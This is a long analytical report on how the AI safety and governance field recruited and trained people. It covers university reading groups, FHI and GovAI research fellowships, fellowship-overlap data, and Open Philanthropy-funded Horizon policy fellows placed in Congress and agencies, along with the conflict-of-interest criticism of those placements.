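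Later syllabuses covered more governments and more present-day problems, but still included few outright opponents of the idea of existential risk. BlueDot Impact (2024) added the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, summaries of European and Chinese rules, and a McKinsey report on economic growth, while keeping an essay by Karnofsky on how AI might overpower humanity. The Harvard group, now called AISST, included pages on labour markets and the concentration of economic power in its draft summer 2025 syllabus (AISST, 2025). At MIT in 2026, students in the week on governance and liability were asked to explain both the strengths and the limits of controlling computing power.

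### The Washington Post investigates

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post published an investigation of these groups, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). She counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Most of the groups were less than eighteen months old. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to fight rogue AI, a sum that also covered think tanks, prizes and YouTube channels.

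Mukobi's plan for Stanford was to recruit many students and "funnel" the most promising into the field. To protect the group's reputation, he wrote, "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." His emails advertising a for-credit seminar described the promise of AI and the danger of human extinction but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, liked how readable the movement's online writing was but said it bypassed expert review: "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked" away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending.

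Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response too, and that both problems came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. The foundation had funded work on the theoretical risks partly because others considered them speculative and neglected them. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. Luby, who taught with Edwards, thought nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

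Levine gave a reason to fund work on the problem but did not explain why students should learn about it mainly from other students whom the funder paid. The plan to avoid unsympathetic professors is more troubling than the free tea, because those professors were well placed to point out technical mistakes. Edwards did see the gap closing, because a postdoctoral fellow was about to teach alignment as a regular class in Stanford's computer science department.

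### Criticism from inside

People within or near the movement had raised similar concerns earlier. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* objected to organisers who read introductions from a script and recorded details of conversations in a contact database without asking. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play any series of moves that would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher.

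The essay also offers a speculative model, with examples from a handful of friends, of how such habits could change a group's membership. Organisers count highly engaged members because they are easy to count. A student who challenges the assumptions at the first session is thanked but not answered, and leaves, while one who wants a purpose and finds the arguments persuasive stays and may be running the group a year later. This matters for governance because the movement's leaders had ranked government and policy expertise first among the skills they lacked, and technical AI expertise sixth. If pushy recruiting mostly put off sceptics and people with political experience, it was failing to bring in the expertise the movement needed most.

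The former Columbia president thought retreats made this worse because newcomers spend days among confident people, have no time to look up counterarguments, and find it awkward to disagree with their hosts. Afterwards, he found that people asked him to justify his doubts about AI safety but never asked believers to justify their belief. Another former organiser replied that he could probably have got funding by falsely saying he prioritised AI safety.

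Some readers thought the Columbia evidence was weak. One argued that two out of five students choosing AI safety is hardly groupthink, and that nobody expects people who put climate change first to have a degree in climate science. This reader thought a better test was whether the students could give their reasons in their own words. The former president also suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, since the people who became most involved often already had similar views.

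The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that her team questioned would-be organisers with counterarguments, and most often refused support because applicants agreed with the ideas without understanding them. Organisers now had to request stipends instead of getting them by default, received the full amount only at the end of term, and might lose them altogether. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions, but wanted students to have other communities to go back to. These changes were sensible, but her team had no control over Open Philanthropy's much larger payments.

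### From effective altruism to AI safety

William MacAskill also replied to the Columbia essay. He said he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He suggested that AI safety should have its own movement because he feared it would otherwise end up "eating" effective altruism. One reader worried that separation would leave each side with less disagreement, since general groups at least kept people with different priorities talking.

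Students were already separating AI safety from effective altruism. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, organisers could point to the news instead of starting with moral philosophy. That same month, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, which damaged effective altruism's reputation. In the Netherlands, completions of the introductory effective altruism fellowship fell 27%, from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, according to replies to a forum question by Leong (2024), though data from one country is not enough to tell how much FTX contributed. By March 2023, the Harvard AI safety group had 35 members and about 50 other students in its fellowship, as Nyandoro reported in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*.

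Support for the new clubs grew as well. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports AI safety groups, runs the Pathfinder fellowship for their organisers. Every semester, the Harvard group offers an eight-week policy fellowship that provides dinner and assigns no homework. It also holds weekend retreats with MIT AI Alignment, which students from other universities attend. CAIAC, a student AI safety group, sent members to the spring 2025 retreat, where they heard from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offers a further step, a ten-week research fellowship with an $8,000 stipend and free housing. Fellows work in an office that the initiative shares with the Harvard and MIT groups.

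The charge of elitism has some merit because that help is concentrated around two famous universities. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (2024), the CEA Groups Team also announced plans to support selected groups more intensively. Organisers can defend this as a way to reach people likely to gain influence, but it narrows the range of backgrounds among those who later write AI policy.

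Groups elsewhere rely more on shared materials. In spring 2023, students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison founded an AI safety initiative with its own local programmes. AISTR, another local group, modelled a five-week governance course on BlueDot's and received nearly twice as many applications as it had places. Some participants went on to take BlueDot's courses. Many groups still struggle to start, stay active and find new leaders.

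## Research fellowships at the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI

Research fellowships paid students to write their own work on AI governance, whereas reading courses had them discuss other people's. Fellows had a supervisor to advise them and experienced researchers nearby. Many of the fellowships were at FHI at first, and later at GovAI.

### Two years to explore

In the 2017 essay where Flynn told most effective altruists to wait, he also mentioned that several people were thinking of starting programmes for newcomers. Sandberg remembers great interest whenever FHI advertised a job, but he and his colleagues often found candidates too absorbed in one narrow topic and not interested enough in how it connected with other research.

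In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started two programmes to develop researchers. Its doctoral scholarships went to Oxford students whose work fitted FHI's interests, in subjects from law and computer science to clinical medicine and zoology. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, employed young researchers for two years. Scholars did not have to join Allan Dafoe's governance group or even study AI. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* page, the programme aimed to teach people to choose projects by their long-term consequences.

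Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then made a short case for two of the projects. Those who passed this stage did a trial task and an interview. Scholars spent most of their time on their own work. They could take on a six-week project under a supervisor up to four times a year. They met a personal adviser every fortnight, and in the second year they spent three to six months on a larger project.

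*What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020) draws on comments that Rose Hadshar, who managed the programme, gathered from about 11 of its first 19 scholars. One called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. Another had expected to cope well after writing a mathematics thesis with barely any supervision, but often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going fast enough. In mathematics, it had at least been possible to tell whether a proof was valid. A philosopher missed having senior people in the same subject. One scholar said the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", meaning its emphasis on judging everything by results, took some getting used to. A doctorate would have given the scholars closer guidance but much less freedom to change direction.

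Ten research scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in autumn 2020, and its *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers the eight who agreed to make their plans public. Ashwin Acharya became an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and began a part-time master's in security studies. Carina Prunkl went to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Three others took or kept jobs at FHI, in biosecurity, technical AI safety and running the scholars programme. The other three chose a doctorate, a master's in economics, and a new research institute with a $200,000 grant. Only two of the eight went straight into AI policy or ethics. FHI was training people for longtermist work in general, not only for AI governance.

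Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records two grants in May 2020, together worth about £1.3 million, to hire future scholars. The Faculty of Philosophy began a hiring freeze that year, and Sandberg says the freeze eventually led the institute to lose its lead researchers and, especially, a promising group of junior ones.

Sandberg had other complaints about university rules. Because dismissing anyone was practically impossible, FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. The university also made it very hard to hire people without a conventional academic record, which he says sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups. A training scheme inside Oxford could therefore take more risks on newcomers than FHI could when filling ordinary research posts.

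### The summer of 2020

FHI also took over a summer fellowship that the Centre for Effective Altruism no longer wanted to run. FHI expected to offer six to twelve places in Oxford, according to its call for applications, *FHI Summer Research Fellowship*. When the pandemic closed the office, Hadshar and her co-organiser, Eliana Lorch, moved the fellowship online, cut the stipend to £750 and took 27 people for six weeks. Thirteen of them worked on AI governance, more than on any other subject.

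The organisers' *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* gives the main goal as helping young people "to do better things from a longtermist perspective" than they otherwise would have. The organisers hoped to change career plans, teach skills and introduce people to one another. They did not expect most of the benefit to come from finished papers, because six weeks was rather short for producing them. Hadshar arranged about 80 introductions, mainly to FHI researchers. The median fellow arrived knowing five people more experienced in long-term questions whom they felt comfortable asking for advice, and gained six more.

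The immediate effect on careers was modest. One fellow got a paid research position with their mentor, another received two grants, and four became more likely to do work with longtermist implications. Two decided during the six weeks that research was probably not for them. The organisers judged the fellowship clearly worthwhile but not "clearly an outstanding success", and expected more of its effects to appear later. They made no particular effort to draw out criticism, for instance through anonymous forms, so their assessment may be too favourable.

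Fifteen fellows reported mental health difficulties during that pandemic summer, and four of them said the fellowship had contributed, for example through its unclear standards of success. One fellow complained of too much of an "in" culture around effective altruism and rationality. FHI did not open the summer fellowship to applicants in 2021.

### Three months at GovAI

GovAI's fellowship is longer than FHI's summer programme and covers one field. For summer 2023, GovAI asked for a written application by mid-January, gave selected candidates a paid work test in February, interviewed in March and announced decisions in April. For the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, GovAI added an automated assessment of about 20 minutes before the work test. A work test lets unknown applicants show what they can do, and paying for it helps those who cannot take the time unpaid.

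Fellows do not need a finished plan when they arrive. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a question with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network, whom they meet every week. They also attend seminars and Q&A sessions with experts, and share unfinished work with one another. A research manager helps them decide what to produce, such as a journal article, policy report, op-ed or blog post. In 2026 fellows worked in London and received a £12,000 stipend plus travel support.

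Staff and fellows also discuss what the fellows might do next. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* lists past fellows who went on to work in government and at GovAI, OpenAI, the think tank RAND and the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Others returned to universities. GovAI later added a one-year Research Scholar post, which offers some of the freedom of the old FHI programme.

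These places soon became hard to get. In May 2023, Stein-Perlman (2023) complained in *AI strategy career pipeline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that several summer programmes had disappeared and that the field was presumably missing out on a lot of talent. Ben Garfinkel, who had been in Dafoe's original group at FHI and now directs GovAI, replied that the summer fellowship's acceptance rate was "something like 5%" and would probably keep falling. He wrote that GovAI had to reject people who seemed "really promising", and he welcomed other organisations that wanted to start programmes.

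FHI had been about as selective:

| Programme | Applicants | Places taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI Research Scholars, first cohort (2018) | about 150 | 9 | 6% |
| FHI Research Scholars, second cohort | about 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism summer fellowship, 2019 | about 90 | 11 | 12% |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | about 300 | 27 | 9% |
| GovAI summer fellowship, 2023 | not given | not given | about 5% |

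The FHI figures leave out people who declined an offer, so its true acceptance rates were a little higher.

Hadshar's recollection somewhat eases the concern that, with so many applicants, personal connections decided who got in. She recalled that just under half of the research scholars were unknown to everyone on the selection committee before they applied, and that she had spoken only once with about half of the others. One scholar from the first cohort had worked for an effective altruist organisation since 2016 but knew none of the other eight even moderately well, and was pleased by this, having thought the movement too insular. However, an applicant unknown to the committee could still be an active effective altruist, as this scholar was.

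### What the selectors looked for

FHI wanted research scholars who were curious and took initiative, and who would "pay attention to scope and long-term impact". Its staff thought an intuitive feel for long-term outcomes would help scholars throughout the programme. Asked what mistakes ruled out otherwise qualified applicants, Hadshar mentioned overconfidence and describing a project's value too narrowly, without discussing its long-term value. For the 2020 summer fellowship, selectors also considered how relevant a research question was to improving the long-term future. Applicants more interested in present-day problems would have started at a disadvantage, as with advising calls at 80,000 Hours.

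GovAI's four selection criteria in 2023 were less tied to a philosophy. Selectors looked for quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement about which research to pursue, and "team fit", which covered openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort with uncertainty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. GovAI still sought people considering careers on the "long-term implications of advanced AI".

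By 2026 the wording of the four criteria was almost unchanged, but the description of the work was different. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* refers to the "lasting implications of AI", while the 2026 research track is for people who want to help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. The suggested backgrounds became more practical too. In 2023 the disciplines GovAI welcomed included history, sociology, law and philosophy. Its 2026 list, which it said was not exhaustive, instead named biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* was open to established professionals new to the field as well as people early in their careers.

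GovAI also offers fellowships to people who do not want to be researchers. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* says the field particularly needs operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal with policymakers. Applied fellows have organised an event, planned communications for a new AI safety organisation and written policy memos. Flynn reported a shortage of operations staff at FHI in 2017, well before GovAI created this track.

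The Washington programme differs more from the early fellowships. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* stresses "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" and invites fellows from different political backgrounds. GovAI selected fellows through a written application, an abstract reasoning test, interviews and reference checks. The stipend was $21,000 for three months. Congressional staffers and think-tank researchers could ask to participate part-time, and promising undergraduates could apply. All applicants needed the right to work in the United States.

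GovAI now runs the Washington fellowship twice a year, with about 20 people each time. Applications for its 2027 summer fellowships in London and Washington closed on 22 November 2026. On the 2027 applied track, newcomers can spend three months on projects that GovAI and partner organisations propose. Past proposals came from organisations including the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

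### How some of the fellows got there

Several people with documented careers also went through ERA, a summer fellowship in Cambridge. ERA began as the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which in 2022 offered ten paid weeks of research to anyone who wanted to try it, including undergraduates. ERA has since supported over 200 fellows across its programmes. In 2023 it profiled six of them and warned that they were not a representative sample.

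Catherine Brewer's route from 80,000 Hours to Open Philanthropy included two fellowships. She did the first in Cambridge in 2022, after one year of a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. She studied how governments adopt surveillance technology and modelled what might lead them to use AI for it. The other fellows were "by far" her favourite part. At GovAI the next summer, she examined cases in which US regulation had changed quickly. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Brewer calls the GovAI fellowship "super helpful" because she had more time to find out what people in the field were doing, and says it improved her network. In her final year at Oxford, she ran the governance team of the student AI safety group. Each step prepared her for the next, though she was already interested in AI safety before her first fellowship.

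Before her ERA fellowship in 2023, Claire Dennis had earned a master's in public affairs from Princeton, worked on climate change and AI policy, and represented the university at a UN climate conference. At ERA she helped write a report on how the UN could help govern advanced AI. She called the fellowship "a pivotal step" and said it introduced her to a small but growing group of people who were aware of the technology's risks. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she later became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Her career is an example of how a fellowship can help someone who has useful expertise but lacks contacts in a new field.

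Iyngkarran Kumar studied physics and computer science at Durham, where he took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and organised a similar reading group. At ERA, with a mentor from the research group Rethink Priorities, he modelled how an advanced AI system might carry out a cyberattack. He then got a one-year job forecasting AI's effects and thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had it without the fellowship. ERA now lists him at GovAI. Of the three fellows, he most strongly credits a fellowship with changing what he did next, but he too had spent much of his degree preparing for this work.

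For others, a fellowship mattered less. Charlie Harrison, a former co-president of the effective altruism society at University College London, heard of ERA from friends who had done it. After a summer studying whether protests could slow AI, he was unsure whether he would stay in the area. Neel Nanda, now a senior technical researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his internship at FHI was "kind of useless impact wise". A later internship at DeepMind did more to convince him that AI safety was a real career. ERA's list also includes Gabriel Mukobi, who had announced Stanford's AI safety group and is listed as being at the US AI Safety Institute.

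### Did the same people go round the fellowships?

Brewer's two fellowships in a row could suggest that a few programmes keep taking the same people. Christopher Clay studied a similar question in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. He found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Some of the nine programmes, such as MATS, the largest, are mainly technical. The nine also include Talos, which puts more weight on placements, and the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

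| Fellowship | Alumni in the data | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

GovAI's strongest links were with ERA (13), IAPS (9) and Talos (7). People more often did another fellowship after ERA than before it, so ERA seems to have been partly a feeder for other programmes, as it was for Brewer. These links are as numerous as the strongest ones among technical programmes, although the governance programmes are much smaller. Still, only 12.4% of all alumni, and 15 of GovAI's 118, had done a fellowship before, which is evidence against the same people simply moving between programmes.

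But Clay counted only fellowships. Harrison had led a student effective altruism group and heard of ERA through other effective altruists, yet he would count as a newcomer in these data if ERA was his first fellowship. The figures are therefore of little use for estimating how many fellows came from student groups, reading courses or advising calls. Clay also notes that people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn than prestigious ones, which would make the share with earlier experience look too low.

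Clay chose the nine programmes somewhat arbitrarily and estimates that the profiles cover at most half of all alumni. People who left the field have less reason to advertise a fellowship in it. The link counts are hard to reconcile with the table, since GovAI and IAPS share nine links but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni appear to have done another fellowship. The individual totals add up to only 18 more than 647, so Clay may have assigned most people to just one programme.

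The estimate that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety is even weaker, because Clay used AI tools to extract the data quickly and admits to "eyeballing" who counted as working in the field. Readers were surprised that the share was so high. One asked how many had gone to the companies building the most advanced AI, and Clay estimated about 4.5%, or 30 people, excluding those on the companies' safety teams. Nobody has yet worked out how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and Clay was still looking for collaborators to study this.

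### Mentors, places and jobs

In a reply to Stein-Perlman, Marcel D blamed the shortage of places partly on a belief that every newcomer needs a mentor. He wrote that experienced people had little time to spare, so organisations dismissed any programme without close guidance. He had done at least four unpaid internships with little relevance to AI governance and would "gladly" have taken a relevant one with almost no mentoring. He thought interns could give each other feedback, and he had an idea for a programme in which less than one full-time researcher would oversee more than 15 juniors.

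FHI's experience in 2020 gives him some support. Hadshar and Lorch found 18 volunteer mentors for 24 fellows and knew of at least ten others who would probably have helped if a fellow had been working on the right topic. They estimated that the mentors spent about 170 hours in total, or roughly seven per fellow. Eight fellows would have liked a mentor who knew more about their subject, but most of them were still very happy with the one they had. But leaving mentoring out would have removed the part of the programme that fellows rated highest.

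These arrangements depended heavily on whom people knew. The FHI organisers found mentors through their own network as the need arose, and in two cases they matched a fellow with a mentor partly because they expected the two to get on. Both fellows went on to further paid work with their mentors. Matching people who will get on is sensible, but it lets personal affinity influence who gets a first job. GovAI has since made support more regular by employing research managers, each responsible for around ten fellows in Washington.

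Garfinkel answered that GovAI had far more strong applicants than places, and he did not think it could expand enough to meet the need. Another commenter found a 5% acceptance rate unremarkable, since major academic grants in his field had similar odds. But many applicants for such grants already have a job, while a rejected graduate may have no other way into AI governance.

Both explanations can be true, because a lack of willing supervisors also limits the number of places. In summer 2023, MATS offered to support seven possible mentors in AI governance and strategy. Only two joined, and after looking at the applicants, one took three scholars and the other took none. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities wrote that his organisation could not run its own fellowship that year because of limited staff capacity and finances, especially after FTX collapsed.

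Wildeford thought a bigger problem came after the fellowship, when people needed permanent jobs. Clay's finding that 11.1% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards fits this, although one reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers instead of three. GovAI now also tries to create employers by offering a one-year salaried post to people who want to start an organisation, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. Alumni of its programmes had already founded the Safe AI Forum, which brings together researchers and officials from different countries, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies.

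## Policy fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy

Policy fellows worked in government offices and think tanks while a foundation paid their salaries, whereas fellows at FHI and GovAI wrote about what governments should do. Open Philanthropy started its own policy fellowship programme in 2021 for people interested in US policy on AI, biotechnology and similar technologies. It expected most fellows to be new to policy work.

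### From application to placement

Applications for the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship closed on 15 September 2021, and the first fellows started work in 2022. Open Philanthropy looked for people who cared about the "long-term societal impacts" of these technologies or already had relevant knowledge or experience. Applicants needed the right to work in the United States, and fellows had to live in Washington. Permanent residents could apply, but they might not be able to get the security clearance that some posts, mostly in the executive branch, required. Applicants sent a CV, a personal statement, a short essay and a statement of motivation of up to 200 words. Outside advisers helped Open Philanthropy assess the applicants.

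The programme had four tracks:

| Track | Expected background | Training | Time to find a host | First term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Several years of work, expertise in the technology, preferably a graduate degree | 8 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 12 months |
| Congress | Much the same, plus an interest in working on several issues at once | 3 weeks, full-time | 3 weeks | 12 months |
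| Think tank, senior | Several years of research and writing, preferably a doctorate | 8 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 12 months |
| Think tank, junior | A recent bachelor's or master's degree | 8 weeks, part-time | 2 months | 6 months |

The part-time training took about seven hours a week online, plus a weekend in Washington, so people could keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They practised writing for policymakers, learned how the relevant institutions work and looked for offices that might suit them. Candidates for congressional placements moved to Washington immediately and were paid from the first day of training.

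Each candidate had to persuade a host office to take them. Open Philanthropy staff helped by suggesting hosts, introducing candidates to people who worked there, coaching them for interviews and contacting hiring managers. Candidates who did not secure a host in time left the programme. The rest became fellows and worked full time for their hosts. A congressional fellow could expect to draft legislation and prepare hearings, while one in an agency might write policy documents and brief senior officials. Junior fellows could extend their stay to 12 months and the others to 24. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host required.

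The host therefore gained a full-time worker without paying a salary. Open Philanthropy had good reason to expect that offices would want fellows. TechCongress, an older fellowship that places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. In 2019, about 100 congressional offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Offices wanted the help, but they may not have been willing to pay for it themselves.

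Congress still employs few AI specialists of its own. Irwin (2026) reported in the newsletter Transformer in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have a staffer who worked only on AI. In most offices, one staffer handles AI along with several other subjects and relies on committee staff for technical knowledge. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was about to hire what looked like the first dedicated AI staffer, in a position he also called a fellowship.

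### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

The fellowship grew out of Remco Zwetsloot's experience of hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had helped to launch. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting many people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people but knew of very few programmes to send them to.

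Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy, which was also CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate the fellowship. After one round, he launched the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate organisation, which has run the fellowship ever since. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class and then made grants to help Horizon start. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence.

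The design changed little, though training now took about ten weeks and fellows could spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and juniors $70,000, plus a stipend for health insurance. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Pay has since risen. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing on effective altruism's opportunities board puts pay at $113,000, or $75,000 for juniors, and Rutgers University advertises the 2027 cohort at $78,000 to more than $190,000.

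Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of donors. By late 2023 its donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year.

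Horizon's funding sources for 2024 are harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, where a donor recommends grants but the filing names only the manager. These entries therefore do not show how much Horizon still depended on its first backers.

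### The law on outside salaries

In its 2023 investigation of the fellowship, Politico named the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these salaries, and other outlets repeated this. The Act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a state or local government, a university or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency and the lender agree on who pays the salary, and the lender can pay all of it. During the assignment, the borrowed worker must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws.

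This fits a fellow at the Department of Defense better than one in a senator's office, because the Act's definition of a federal agency covers executive departments, courts and certain bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but does not list members' personal offices or congressional committees. Fellows in those offices work under House or Senate ethics rules. The House ethics manual, for example, allows members to accept fellows paid by someone else, but not to give them duties that benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

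Press accounts that cite the 1970 Act as the legal basis for all the placements are therefore correct for agencies but not for Congress. A company that sponsors a fellow clearly benefits if the fellow helps weaken a regulation that costs it money, but the wording of the House rule makes it much less clear whether a foundation benefits, in the sense the rule intends, when a fellow helps pass a law the foundation thinks is good for the world.

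### Think tanks and grants to individuals

Open Philanthropy spent far more on the think tanks than on the first fellows. It committed $55 million to CSET before the centre opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The total was more than thirty times the cost of the 2022 class. In spring 2023 it gave $15.5 million to RAND, a much older research organisation that advises the US government. Both think tanks belonged to the same network as the fellowship. Jason Matheny founded CSET, later became RAND's chief executive and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET.

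Open Philanthropy named CSET as a possible host when it invited applications in 2021, so it could be paying for both a fellow and much of the institution where the fellow worked. A CSET researcher could produce analysis for officials, some of whom might have a fellow from the same programme on their staff. Even if nobody coordinated a message, a congressional office that heard similar advice from a think tank and from its own fellow should not treat the two as fully independent.

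Think tanks also had their own influence. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action the White House was about to announce. As chief executive, he had some reason to stress his staff's achievements when speaking to them, and officials had other advisers. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published the same month, described several newer groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. Moskovitz was among their funders, and some of the groups wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

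Before the fellowship, Open Philanthropy had also given individuals grants for study and career development in AI policy and biosecurity. Those programmes supported a wider range of activities than the fellowship but did not include its tailored training. The grants could pay for a degree or a period of preparation, which suited people who were not ready for a job in Washington.

Horizon now does something similar through its Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme that began in 2025. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes mentoring, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement, reports that the first two cohorts had more than 60 people and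 that Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to them, an average of less than $7,000 each. Horizon planned to take at least 100 to 150 people and give more than $1 million in grants each year.

### What Politico found

In October 2023, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon into the network of AI advisers that Open Philanthropy was funding in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarised the central finding, which was that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

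Where the fellows worked mattered more than how many there were. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on the subject, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had recently presented a plan to license AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

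Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship publicly, under its own name, and listed Congress and the White House among the possible hosts, which is hard to reconcile with Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert. Still, a voter who wrote to one of these senators would have had little reason to suspect that a foundation was paying the person who answered questions about AI.

Lazzaro also compared the fellowship with ordinary lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, around 26 times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. But fellows, unlike lobbyists, don't have to ask for a meeting, and they are present when staff decide what a senator should say.

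### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He said that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress, where they might write the rules for their own field, and called this a conflict of interest.

This is not literally accurate, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation and the fellows did not work for AI companies during their placements. But the foundation had close ties to the industry. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. These ties gave people some grounds to worry that the regulation the foundation considered sensible might also suit the two companies.

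In response to the worry about fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot said that people who have worked at a company do not necessarily support it, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and an office trying to regulate OpenAI could learn a lot from someone who knows how it operates. People defend the revolving door in other industries the same way, and whether the defence holds depends on the person and what they plan to do next.

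Apart from any financial interest, Open Philanthropy had opinions about which AI risks deserved attention, and it was paying people who would advise on them. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that hosts and fellows decide what fellows work on. Its fundraising rules require it to refuse money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that the foundation had a say in the screening, training or placement of fellows, according to The New American, a partisan magazine that retold the Politico story.

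These rules would stop a donor from buying a clause in a bill. They are less of an obstacle to a donor who mainly wants Congress to think harder about advanced AI, because the donor can achieve that by paying for people who understand and care about the subject, without giving them instructions. This is still influence, and a foundation chose where to apply it, though many people would consider it a public service and the offices were free to turn the fellows away.

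The Examiner looked for the fellowships' effects on export controls, which many effective altruists support as a way to keep the most advanced chips from China. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for top chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

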